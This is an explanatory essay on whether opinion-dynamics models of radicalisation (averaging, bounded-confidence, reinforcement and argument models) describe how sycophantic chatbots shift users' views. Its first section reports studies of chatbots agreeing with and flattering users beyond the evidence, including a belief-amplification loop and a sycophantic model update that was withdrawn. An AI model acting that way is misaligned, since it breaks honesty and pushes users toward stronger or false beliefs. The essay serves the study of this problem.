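# Do opinion-dynamics models of radicalisation describe how sycophantic chatbots affect users' views?

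## The question and the ideas it rests on

Opinion dynamics is the mathematical study of how people's views change as they influence one another. Its models usually describe groups, such as circles of friends or the members of a social network. In some models, people who already agree strengthen one another's views until they all hold extreme ones. Around 2025, researchers and journalists began to worry about a seemingly similar process involving only one person, in which a user talks at length with a chatbot that tends to agree and comes away with a stronger view than before. The mathematics of groups may not apply to that case.

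In an invented exchange, a user tells a chatbot that their city should probably charge drivers a small fee to enter the centre. The chatbot says this is a sensible idea and explains how it would clean the air and speed up the buses. The next evening, the user writes that private cars should not be allowed in the centre at all, and the chatbot gives good arguments for that too.

The hypothesis is that exchanges like this form a loop with two links: the view a user expresses changes what the assistant writes, and what the assistant writes changes the view the user holds. The loop needs both links. An assistant that gave everyone the same answer might persuade people, but their growing conviction would not alter its next reply. If the replies don't influence a user, the user's view will stay the same however often the assistant agrees.

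Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, call this loop "bidirectional belief amplification" and tried to estimate both links. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, played a user whose team had not invited them to lunch. A second copy played the chatbot, and a third rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Over 300 conversations of ten turns, the user's paranoia score predicted the chatbot's in the next message (a regression coefficient of 0.45), and the chatbot's predicted the user's (0.37). The second coefficient describes how GPT-4o-mini plays a worried employee, and real employees may behave quite differently.

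*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people said which way they were leaning on choices such as how to invest or how much money to share. Some of them then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it favoured the participant's leaning, so the first link held. The replies also changed decisions, so the second link was present, but on average the conversations moved people away from their leanings, which is the opposite of what the loop requires.

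*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a chatbot that makes up claims at random, regardless of what the user has said. It still misleads some simulated users, but fewer than a chatbot that fits its made-up claims to the user's last message.

### Opinions as numbers

Modelling the loop requires writing an opinion as a number, x. The sign shows which side a person takes, and the size shows how strongly they take it. On restricting cars in the city centre, +0.2 could mean mild support, +0.8 support for a complete ban, −0.2 mild opposition and 0 indifference. Extremity is the distance from zero, |x|.

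Averaging positive and negative opinions can hide a rise in extremity. If a supporter moves from 0.2 to 0.4 and an opponent moves from −0.2 to −0.4, the average opinion stays the same, although extremity has doubled. Conlon and Schwardmann avoid this problem by comparing the average choice of people who leaned one way with that of people who leaned the other, and checking whether the gap widens.

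How certain people are of a view is separate from how extreme the view is. Someone can become fully convinced of a mild view without it becoming any less mild. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, measured both certainty and extremity in experiments where people discussed political topics such as gun control with chatbots. According to Iyer's (2025) summary in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, a chatbot instructed to validate the user raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The two rose together here, but they don't have to, and many studies measure only one.

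False belief is different again, because it needs a fact to be wrong about. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) used a guessing game in which participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to find the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. A participant who guesses "goes up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 feels confirmed but has learned nothing, since the new example fits both rules. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that a person who mistakes such hand-picked examples for independent evidence will grow surer of a guess without getting any closer to the truth. Nobody in this game becomes extreme, because there is no side to take. A person can also hold an extreme view without being wrong about a fact, as may be true of the user who wants every car out of the centre.

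Models of false belief therefore tend to use a probability instead of a signed opinion. Chandra and colleagues define a delusional spiral as a conversation in which the probability a user gives to a false claim keeps rising, and call it catastrophic once that probability reaches a threshold, 99% in their simulations. Being more certain is the same as being further along a probability scale but not a signed one, so a result about one kind of model does not automatically apply to the other. The reported cases of delusion, such as users convinced that they have made a great mathematical discovery, seem mostly to fit the probability scale.

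### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy here means an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the evidence supports. Agreeing with a user who is correct is therefore not sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) bases its measurement on this distinction, counting agreement only where the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance.

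Sycophancy is simple to test for on factual questions. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, ask a question once on its own and once with a wrong belief attached ("I think the answer is X"), and see whether the answer shifts toward the mistake. Whether to ban cars has no agreed correct answer, but one can compare what the assistant writes to supporters with what it writes to opponents. If it tells each side that their case is stronger, something other than the evidence is shaping its replies.

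Researchers disagree about which behaviours count as sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Of these experts, 94.3% thought sycophancy a significant problem in current systems, but their individual ratings of 24 specific behaviours matched poorly. The most useful distinction in the resulting taxonomy is between sycophancy toward a user's position and sycophancy toward the user as a person. Roughly, the first is agreement in substance ("yes, a ban would work") and the second is flattery in tone ("what a perceptive question"). In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the common short definition, "excessive agreement or flattery", which covers both.

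Agreement and praise are also separable inside the models. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5 asks the model what it thinks. The model can endorse the wrong answer, praise the user, do both or do neither. The researchers located a pattern of internal activity for each behaviour and found that they could strengthen one with little effect on the other. An assistant that has stopped flattering users may therefore agree with them as readily as before. It can also agree in substance without saying "you're right". *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses "perspective sycophancy" for replies that excessively mirror a user's viewpoint, for instance by explaining a news story from the user's political perspective.

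The substance of a chatbot's replies seems to matter more to the loop than their flattery. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts drove the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation drove enjoyment. Flattery could still matter by bringing people back to the chatbot, but too much of it may put them off. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants enjoyed an extra-sycophantic chatbot less than the ordinary one and were somewhat less willing to use it again.

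### How training on approval can produce it

Developers first train a language model to predict text. To turn it into an assistant, they have people read two replies to the same message and pick the better one. They use these choices to train a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to score any reply. They then adjust the assistant by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If the people comparing replies even slightly prefer those that share their views, agreeing will raise a reply's score, and training will make agreement more common without anyone having to ask for it.

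Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made the early case for this account. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies by 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and fitted a regression to predict which reply people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Its effect was modest, though, since no feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthful replies also had an advantage. When the researchers used the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 to select replies more aggressively, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

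*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains why a small bonus can nevertheless have a large effect. In an idealised version of the training, a reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(βr), where r is the reply's score and β sets how strongly training favours high-scoring replies. Suppose, for simplicity, that every reply endorsing a false claim scores 0.2 more than every reply correcting it, and that β is 5. Training then multiplies the odds of endorsement by e, or about 2.7. A model that used to endorse the claim half the time now does so 73% of the time, while one that did so 1% of the time still does so less than 3% of the time. The bonus therefore adds the most percentage points when the model often gave both kinds of reply before training, which is presumably common on matters of opinion.

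Something like this may have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days because it was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, but it did not isolate the effect of each change.

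Among the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, 88.7% agreed that preference training is the primary cause of sycophancy. The newest data suggest they were a bit too confident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded nearly 42,000 examples from three collections of human preferences and found that the preferred reply was usually about as agreeable as the rejected one. Where the two differed, people preferred the more agreeable reply more often, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. Much of that difference came from cases where the user was right.

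In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, though, the margin that matters is the one for cases where the user is wrong, and it differs sharply between the collections. For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the margin was 23.4 points among visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and −2.3 points among the annotators of Community Alignment, who came from five countries. Training on approval clearly can produce sycophancy, then, but the amount depends on who gives the approval.

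Sycophancy can also increase after training is over. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, which strengthens the first link of the loop.

### Positive feedback

In positive feedback, a change produces effects that push further in the same direction. This can lead to runaway growth or be harmless, depending on how large the resulting change is compared with the original one.

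Suppose the user starts at an opinion of 0.20, and the first reply shifts them by 0.10. Call the total shift so far d. After each further round,

new d = m × old d + s

where s is any fresh push from the latest reply, and m is the fraction of the old shift still present one round later. This fraction combines what the user retains unaided with what the assistant's response to the stronger opinion gives back. If the user alone would retain 0.3 and the loop raises that to 0.5, the feedback is positive, and the old shift still halves every round.

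| Opinion after round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.5, no fresh push | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| m = 0.5, fresh push of 0.10 every round | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| m = 1.2, no fresh push | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 3.39 |

The effect fades in the first row. In the second, it settles at a new level of 0.40, because the total shift approaches s/(1 − m) whenever m is below 1. In the third, it keeps growing, and on a real questionnaire the user would reach the end of the scale.

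A model of the user and the chatbot has to get the direction of change in the user's views right, and intuition is a poor guide to it. When Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict their results, 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people further apart. In a model, the direction can depend on a single assumption. A reply that repeats the user's view at the same strength leaves that view unchanged if users move toward the position a reply expresses, but makes it more extreme if each reply pushes them further in the direction it supports.

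The model also has to predict the size of the shift correctly. Rathje and colleagues found a shift of 2.68 points with a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic, but no significant effect on extremity with the chatbot that had no such instructions. A model that sends every user to the end of the scale within a dozen messages is wrong even if it predicts the right direction.

The hardest thing to get right is how the change grows with the length of the conversation. In the table, the user who will settle at 0.40 is ahead after three rounds of the user whose view will keep moving, and after five rounds the two are almost level. An experiment with one short conversation covers only the early rounds in the left-hand columns, while the fear that chatbots radicalise people is about the later rounds in the right-hand columns.

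## Averaging and bounded-confidence models: why similarity alone does not create extremes

In the oldest mathematical models of opinion, people move toward the opinions they meet, which researchers call assimilation. However long a group talks, nobody becomes more extreme than its most extreme member was at the start. This holds even if people listen only to those who already think much as they do, although like-minded company is often blamed for radicalisation.

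### Repeated averaging

The social psychologist John French proposed a model of this kind in 1956, and the best-known version bears the name of the statistician Morris DeGroot, who analysed it in 1974. In each round, all members of a group replace their opinions with a weighted average of everyone's, including their own:

x(t+1) = Wx(t)

Here x(t) is the list of opinions in round t, and W is a table of weights. Each row of W shows how much one person listens to each member of the group. No weight is negative, and every row sums to 1.

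Suppose Ana, Ben and Carol are discussing whether to restrict cars in the city centre. Ana mildly supports it (0.2), Ben supports it somewhat more (0.4) and Carol wants a near-complete ban (0.9). Ana and Carol each talk to Ben but never to each other.

| | Weight on Ana | Weight on Ben | Weight on Carol | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.388 | 0.475 |
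| Ben | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.400 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Carol | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.900 | 0.650 | 0.563 | 0.475 |

In the first round, Ana moves to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.30, Ben to 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.475, and Carol to 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65. The second round applies the same weights to the new opinions, so Ana moves to 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.475, or about 0.39. A researcher who measured only Ana would see her support nearly double in two rounds and eventually more than double. But she is moving toward views that Ben and Carol already held, while Carol's support falls substantially.

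*Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) gives a formula for the minimum speed at which such a group converges. For each pair of people, the formula adds up the weight they both place on the same members of the group. Ana and Carol both place 0.5 on Ben and have nothing else in common, so their total is 0.5, and the other pairs share more. The smallest total is the minimum fraction by which the range of opinions shrinks each round. The distance between Ana and Carol falls from 0.70 to 0.35 to 0.175, halving exactly each round.

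The proof that nobody can leave the starting range takes only a few lines. Let m be the lowest opinion in the current round and M the highest. Person i's next opinion is the sum of w_ij x_j over everyone in the group, where w_ij is the weight that i places on person j. Replacing every opinion in that sum with M cannot make it smaller, because no weight is negative, and the result is exactly M, because the weights sum to 1. Replacing every opinion with m cannot make the sum larger, and the result is m. Hence

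m ≤ x_i(t+1) ≤ M

for every person i. The next round therefore starts with all opinions between m and M, and the same argument applies again, for as many rounds as one likes.

The proof assumes only that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so a model that creates new extremes by changing the weights must break one of these assumptions. If the weights summed to 1.1, two people who both held an opinion of 0.5 would move to 0.55 after talking, a simple form of the reinforcement discussed in the next section. A negative weight would push a person away from an opinion they disliked. In *Models of Social Influence*, Flache, Mäs and colleagues (2017) classify models with this kind of repulsion separately, partly because opinions in them can move outside the initial range.

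The proof still holds if the weights change from one round to the next, and Hegselmann and Krause use this to model people whose positions harden. In their example, one person never moves, and a second listens a little less in every round. If the listener gives the other person a weight of 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the two still end up in full agreement. If the weights fall faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the listener's opinion moves only halfway toward the other person's. One could read this hardening as growing certainty, but it never pushes the listener's opinion outward.

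### People who hold on to their first opinion

DeGroot's rule predicts complete agreement in any group where everybody influences everybody else, at least indirectly. Real groups rarely get that far. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen therefore added an anchor, a pull back toward the opinion a person started with:

x_i(t+1) = a_i x_i(0) + (1 − a_i) × (the weighted average of the group's opinions in round t)

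The number a_i lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the person follows DeGroot's rule, and at 1 they never change their mind. If Ana, Ben and Carol all have an anchor of 0.5, they settle at about 0.28, 0.44 and 0.75. The gap between Ana and Carol shrinks by a third but does not close.

Anchoring people to their starting opinions preserves disagreement without creating new extremes. A person's starting opinion and the group's average both lie within the starting range of opinions, so any mixture of the two does too.

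The group can still become more extreme on average. Hegselmann and Krause repeat an example of Friedkin and Johnsen's in which four people start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 and end at 60, 60, 75 and 75. The person who starts at 75 is completely anchored and doesn't move, and the others move toward that position. The average opinion rises from 52.5 to 67.5 even though the highest opinion falls by ten points.

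Unlike most opinion models, the Friedkin-Johnsen model has been tested in a series of experiments. *Countering Election Sway* (Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis, 2025) cites a judgement by Friedkin and a co-author that no other framework has gone through a comparable series of tests with human subjects. Friedkin is hardly a neutral judge, since he helped invent the model, but the anchor is probably the most plausible ingredient in these models because people tend to return to views they have held for a long time.

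### Listening only to similar people

Anchors explain why people keep disagreeing better than they explain why a population splits into distinct camps with few people in between. Hegselmann and Krause quote the psychologist Robert Abelson, who wondered in 1964 "what on earth one must assume" to get a community divided in two.

One answer is that people ignore opinions too far from their own, an idea called bounded confidence. *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007) reports that two research groups independently presented models of it in 2000.

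In the Hegselmann–Krause model, everyone moves in each round to the plain average of all opinions within a distance ε of their own, their own included:

x_i(t+1) = the average of x_j(t) over all j with |x_i(t) − x_j(t)| ≤ ε

In the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, two people meet at random. Nothing happens if their opinions differ by more than ε. Otherwise each moves toward the other by a fraction μ of the gap, with μ at most 1/2:

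x_i becomes x_i + μ(x_j − x_i), and x_j becomes x_j + μ(x_i − x_j)

At μ = 1/2 the two people meet in the middle.

Both rules are still averages. Someone with four people in reach, counting themselves, gives each a weight of 1/4 and everyone else a weight of 0. When two people meet, each gives their own opinion a weight of 1 − μ and the other's a weight of μ. The weights are never negative and always sum to 1, so the proof above applies unchanged to both models.

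In the following example, six people follow the Hegselmann–Krause rule with ε = 0.4. Three oppose the restrictions on cars and three support them.

| Start | Round 1 | Round 2 and after |
|---|---|---|
| −0.90 | −0.75 | −0.60 |
| −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| −0.30 | −0.45 | −0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The two mildest people, at −0.30 and 0.20, are too far apart to ever listen to each other. Each hears only from their own side, and the gap between them grows from 0.5 to 1.1. This looks like polarisation if we consider only these two people. But the people at the ends, at −0.90 and 0.80, become milder, because they also hear only from their own side, where everyone else is milder than they are.

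Hegselmann and Krause found the same pattern in larger simulations. They gave 625 simulated people random opinions between 0 and 1 and varied ε. The simulations ended with 38 different opinions when ε was 0.01, two camps when it was 0.15, and full agreement when it was 0.25. If opinions start evenly spaced, the changes begin at the edges, where people have neighbours on only one side, and spread toward the centre. As the edges move in, opinions bunch together there, and the bunches attract people from less crowded parts of the scale, including some from near the middle. Eventually a gap wider than ε opens, and the camps on either side can no longer influence each other. The range of opinions only shrinks from the first round to the last.

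### What homophily can and cannot do

Homophily is the tendency to interact more with people whose opinions are similar to one's own. In averaging models, homophily by itself does not make groups drift toward extremes, although many people believe it does. Flache and colleagues state in their review that opinions "never leave the initial range" under a bias toward similar people, even one strong enough to split a population into clusters.

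The example with six people suggests why the mistake is so easy to make. Average extremity is 0.55 at both the start and the end. If all six had listened to one another, they would have met at −0.05, close to indifference. By keeping the two groups apart, homophily preserved extremity that contact with the other side would have removed. A society that has stopped moderating its members' views may have a serious problem, but a different one from a society in which agreement itself makes views stronger.

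Some of the confusion probably comes from models that combine similarity bias with a second mechanism. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics*, call this second mechanism "directional updating": a message moves people further toward the side it supports, however strong their view already is. They note that most models with directional updating also include similarity bias. When opinions in such a model move to the extremes, directional updating pushes them outward, and similarity bias ensures that people on each side keep getting pushed the same way.

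Homophily can even help a population agree. Gargiulo and Gandica (2018), in *The role of homophily in the emergence of opinion controversies*, built simulated social networks by adding one person at a time. Each newcomer was more likely to connect to people who already had many connections and held similar opinions. A parameter, β, set how much similarity counted. The simulated people then influenced their contacts by the Deffuant–Weisbuch rule. Without homophily (β = 0), they reached full agreement only if their tolerance for different opinions was at least 0.5. As β increased, agreement required less tolerance.

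Suppose someone at 0.9 ignores any opinion more than 0.3 away. If their only contacts are at 0 and 0.1, nobody can influence them, and they stay at 0.9. If they know someone at 0.7, the two can meet at 0.8, and the person at 0.7 may in turn know someone at 0.5. In a homophilous network, radicals mostly know people slightly less radical than themselves, and these contacts form a chain back to the centre. Each community agrees quickly, and neighbouring communities then slowly converge.

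Gargiulo and Gandica found this result in a network that stayed fixed while opinions changed, so nobody could drop a friend over a disagreement. The result reverses when a dominant news source always broadcasts the opinion +1. People whom the broadcasts do not win over are connected to one another in a homophilous network and merge into a single opposing camp, whereas in an ordinary network they are isolated from one another. With homophily, this resistance appeared when only about 20% of interactions were with the news source, compared with about 40% without it.

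One kind of similarity bias comes closer to the popular belief. Hegselmann and Krause also simulated people who listen further in the direction they already lean, so that someone on the left takes in views well to their left but few to their right. As this bias grew, the two camps settled further apart, and at its strongest they sat at the two ends of the scale. Hegselmann and Krause call this a "drift to the extremes". Even then nobody went beyond the starting range, because the random starting opinions already covered the whole scale. The bias stopped the centre from pulling the people at the ends inward, so they stayed put while others gradually joined them.

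It is doubtful that people have this bias. Luan, Ancona and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, estimated the opinions of Reddit and Twitter users and compared them with those of the people they replied to or followed. Users' contacts held a narrower range of opinions than chance would produce, and the range often extended further on one side of the user's own view than on the other. But it usually extended further toward the mainstream view around them, not toward more radical positions. The study measured whom people interact with, so it cannot show whether those contacts changed anyone's mind.

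### Stubborn extremists

Averaging can spread extreme opinions through a population if some people hold them from the start and refuse to give them up. Deffuant, Amblard and colleagues (2002) studied this in *How can extremism prevail?*, using a variant of bounded confidence. Each simulated person has an opinion x between −1 and 1 and an uncertainty u, and is open to opinions from x − u to x + u. The extremists are the people nearest the two ends of the scale, and the researchers gave them a very small uncertainty.

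Person i's effect on person j depends on h, the length of the overlap between their ranges. If h is greater than i's uncertainty, u_i, then j's opinion and uncertainty each move toward i's by a fraction μ(h/u_i − 1) of the difference. Otherwise, j does not change.

Suppose an extremist at 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.1 meets a moderate at 0 with an uncertainty of 1.4, and μ is 0.5. The extremist's range runs from 0.8 to 1.0 and lies entirely inside the moderate's, so the overlap h is 0.2. The extremist's influence is 0.5 × (0.2/0.1 − 1) = 0.5, which moves the moderate halfway towards the extremist, to 0.45. The moderate also becomes more certain, with uncertainty falling from 1.4 to 0.75. The extremist's opinion and uncertainty stay the same because h is smaller than the moderate's uncertainty of 1.4.

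Deffuant and colleagues found three outcomes. When moderates were fairly sure of themselves (uncertainty u = 0.4), 96% stayed out of the extremes, even though one person in five was an extremist. With u = 1.2 and slightly more extremists, 43% of the moderates went to one extreme and 56% to the other. The third outcome surprised the researchers. With u = 1.4, 98% of the moderates ended up at the same extreme, even though only 10% of the population were extremists, with equal numbers at each end.

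In that run the moderates first gathered near the centre, as they would in any averaging model, and their uncertainty fell. By chance the cluster lay slightly to one side. Once its members' ranges had narrowed enough, the farther group of extremists could no longer influence them, but the nearer group still could. Occasionally an extremist drew one moderate outward, who then moved back toward the cluster and pulled it slightly outward too. In another run with identical settings, all but one of the moderates ended in the centre.

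Researchers who later reprogrammed the model got significantly different results, so these numbers may not be reliable. Deffuant and colleagues also tried three other versions of bounded confidence. Opinions drifted to a single extreme in two of them but not in the third, where uncertainty shrank so fast that the extremists soon stopped influencing the moderates. The particular percentages seem less sound than the basic mechanism, which is that the average opinion moves toward people who won't change their views, as long as others keep listening to them.

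*Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders* (Hegselmann, 2014) simplified the set-up further. Fifty ordinary people with opinions between 0 and 1 follow the Hegselmann–Krause rule, while a group of radicals stays at 0.9 whatever others think. A charismatic leader who counts as much as ten ordinary people has the same effect on the average as ten radicals, so one model covers both. *Opinion dynamics under the influence of radical groups, charismatic leaders, and other constant signals* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2015) extended the idea to any source that keeps sending the same opinion.

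Hegselmann found that, for some values of ε, adding radicals reduced the number of people who ended up at the radicals' position of 0.9. This can happen when radicals pull some people away too quickly for others to follow. Consider two ordinary people, at 0.5 and 0.7, when ε is 0.24. With one radical, the person at 0.7 is pulled equally from both sides and stays there for a round, which gives the person at 0.5 time to come closer. Both then move up together and end at 0.9. With ten radicals, the person at 0.7 moves to 0.85 in the first round, while the other reaches only 0.6. The gap between them is now 0.25, which is more than ε, so they no longer influence each other and the person at 0.6 stays there permanently.

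Hegselmann also let ordinary people become less open-minded as they came under the radicals' influence. This generally hindered the radicals, because people who listened less were harder to draw all the way to 0.9. He ran each combination of settings only once, from evenly spaced opinions, and warned that random starting opinions might give different results. In *Social Influence of Competing Groups and Leaders in Opinion Dynamics*, Glass and Glass (2020) also found that stubbornness has no single effect. Stubborn groups can make a society more moderate in a range of circumstances, and a small change in the settings can decide which of two such groups attracts everyone else.

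A few stubborn people can change the outcome of a vote, even if their opinions are not especially extreme. Ristache and colleagues used the Friedkin–Johnsen model on networks taken from real data and looked for a few people whose anchors could be strengthened without altering their opinions. In many cases, making a small fraction of the population immovable shifted the median opinion significantly, and the median decides a two-party contest.

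All of these models need someone who already holds the extreme view and does not adjust it to match other people's. A chatbot could fill that role if its operator instructed it to argue for one fixed position with every user. A sycophantic chatbot instead adjusts its position to suit each user. If users simply average their own view with the replies they read, such a chatbot can make their views more extreme only by taking a more extreme position than theirs.

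## Models in which agreement strengthens opinions

In averaging models, people become more extreme only by meeting someone more extreme than they are. In reinforcement models, two people with identical views can still push each other further in the same direction by expressing support. If users respond to a chatbot in this way, it could strengthen their views just by agreeing with them.

### The Baumann model

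Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks*, describe this kind of influence with one equation:

dx_i/dt = −x_i + K Σ_j A_ij(t) tanh(αx_j)

The left-hand side is the rate at which person i's opinion changes. On the right, the term −x_i pulls the opinion toward zero, which represents indifference. If someone heard from nobody, their opinion would weaken by about 63% in one unit of time. The anchor in the Friedkin–Johnsen model instead pulls people back toward the opinion they started with.

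The sum adds up the influence of everyone that person i is hearing from. A_ij(t) is 1 if i is hearing from person j at time t, and 0 otherwise. K sets how strongly people influence one another. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, converts person j's opinion into a number between −1 and 1 with the same sign as the opinion. α determines how quickly that number approaches −1 or 1 as the opinion gets stronger.

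| Opinion of the person speaking | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push when α = 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.245 |
| Push when α = 3 | 0.291 | 0.537 | 0.905 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

Baumann and colleagues interpret α as how controversial the topic is. On a controversial topic, even someone with a mild opinion strongly influences others.

Suppose Ben, who supports the restrictions on cars at 0.4, listens to Ana, who supports them at 0.2. In an averaging model, Ben's support would fall. With K = 3 and α = 3, it rises at 3 × 0.537 − 0.4, or about 1.2 per unit of time, even though Ana's view is milder. With α = 0.05, Ana's push is only 0.03 and Ben's support falls. If Ana opposed the restrictions at −0.2, her push would be negative and Ben would move toward her side.

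The model also has rules for who talks to whom. Each simulated person has an activity level between 0.01 and 1, which is the chance that they contact others in a given time step. Most people's activity is low. An active person influences m others, each of whom influences them back with probability r. In most of the simulations, m was 10 and r was 0.5. All contacts end after one step of 0.01 time units, so people's contacts change much faster than their opinions.

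An active person i chooses person j with a probability proportional to

|x_i − x_j|^(−β)

The exponent β sets the strength of homophily. If one person's opinion is 0.1 away from yours and another's is 1 away, you are equally likely to choose either when β = 0. You are 10 times as likely to choose the closer person when β = 1, and 1,000 times as likely when β = 3. Unlike in the bounded-confidence models, you can still choose someone however far their opinion is from yours.

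### One camp or two

Baumann and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with opinions spread evenly between −1 and 1. With K = 3, they found three kinds of outcome:

| α | β | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | Everyone's opinion converges to zero |
| 3 | 0 | Everyone ends up on the same side, many with extreme opinions |
| 3 | 3 | Two opposed camps form, both with extreme opinions |

In the first row, people strongly prefer similar partners, yet everyone becomes indifferent. This happens even if they all start on the same side, because their influence on one another is too weak to offset the pull toward zero. The second and third rows have the same α, and in both, opinions move far outside their starting range. Reinforcement therefore produces the extremes, and homophily determines whether people form one camp or two.

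At moderate values of β, one of the two camps eventually absorbs the other, but the time this takes grows at least exponentially with β. When homophily is strong, members of the two camps hardly ever meet, so neither camp can win the other over. If everyone ends up on one side, which side it is depends largely on chance. In one run, the average starting opinion was +0.3, but the whole population finished on the negative side.

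Opinions leave the neutral state if Kαn is greater than 1. To see why, suppose everyone holds the same tiny opinion x. For small values, tanh(αx) is almost equal to αx, so a person who hears from n people at a typical moment receives a total push of about Kαnx. The opinion grows if this push is larger than the pull toward zero, which is x.

An average person hears from m⟨a⟩ people who have contacted them, where ⟨a⟩ is the average activity, and from another rm⟨a⟩ people whom they contacted and who influenced them in return. Hence n = (1 + r)m⟨a⟩, and the critical value of α is

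α_c ≈ 1 / ((1 + r)Km⟨a⟩)

In these simulations ⟨a⟩ is about 0.041, so n is about 0.61 and α_c is about 0.54 when K is 3. In the first row α is 0.05, far below this threshold, and in the other rows it is 3, far above it. The formula ignores homophily, but it predicted the transition well in simulations with β = 0.5.

Far above the threshold, the size of a person's opinion depends mostly on how many people they hear from. Every push is then close to 1, so in a one-sided population an opinion settles near K times the number of people heard at once. This gives an opinion of about 1.8 for an average person and about 16 for the most active people, who get responses from about half of the ten people they contact in each step. When Baumann and colleagues reduced r to 0.1, two camps still formed, but their opinions were less extreme because active people got fewer responses from those they contacted.

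### The comparison with Twitter

Baumann and colleagues compared the model with Twitter debates about abortion, Obamacare and gun control, each involving 1,838 to 4,828 users. They inferred a user's political leaning from the news sites the user linked to. The simulations reproduced three patterns in these data. Leanings formed two peaks with few people in between, the most active users had the most one-sided leanings, and people mostly followed others with similar leanings.

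None of this shows that agreement made anyone more extreme. The tweets in each dataset came from a single week, so the researchers could not watch opinions change. People with strong views may post more and follow people they already agree with. The simulations also used different values of K, α and β for each of the three patterns, and they matched the data only in general shape.

Even a record of changing opinions can fit several mechanisms. As Starnini and colleagues point out, someone who hears from a more extreme person on their own side becomes more extreme whether the mechanism is assimilation or reinforcement. Researchers can distinguish the two only when the other person's view is equally strong or milder.

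### New arguments for a shared side

Agreement might strengthen an opinion partly because people can agree for different reasons. If Ana supports the restrictions because of the air and Ben supports them because of the buses, each has two reasons after they talk.

Mäs and Flache (2013), in *Differentiation without Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without Negative Influence*, turned this idea into a model. Each argument counts as +1 or −1, and a person's opinion is the average of the arguments they have in mind. Someone with two arguments for the restrictions and one against has an opinion of 1/3. If a partner with the same opinion gives them a new argument in favour, they have three for and one against, and their opinion rises to 1/2. The partner can gain an argument in the same way, so both may end up more extreme.

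In the main version of the model, people can remember only a fixed number of arguments and forget the one they heard least recently. Mäs and Flache simulated 100 people who each started with five arguments for and five against, drawn from a larger pool. Everyone's opinion therefore started at zero, so any averaging model would predict no change. With very strong homophily, almost everyone was in one of two equal camps at opposite ends of the scale after 30,000 exchanges. With weak homophily, the simulations ended in agreement because people kept hearing arguments from the other side.

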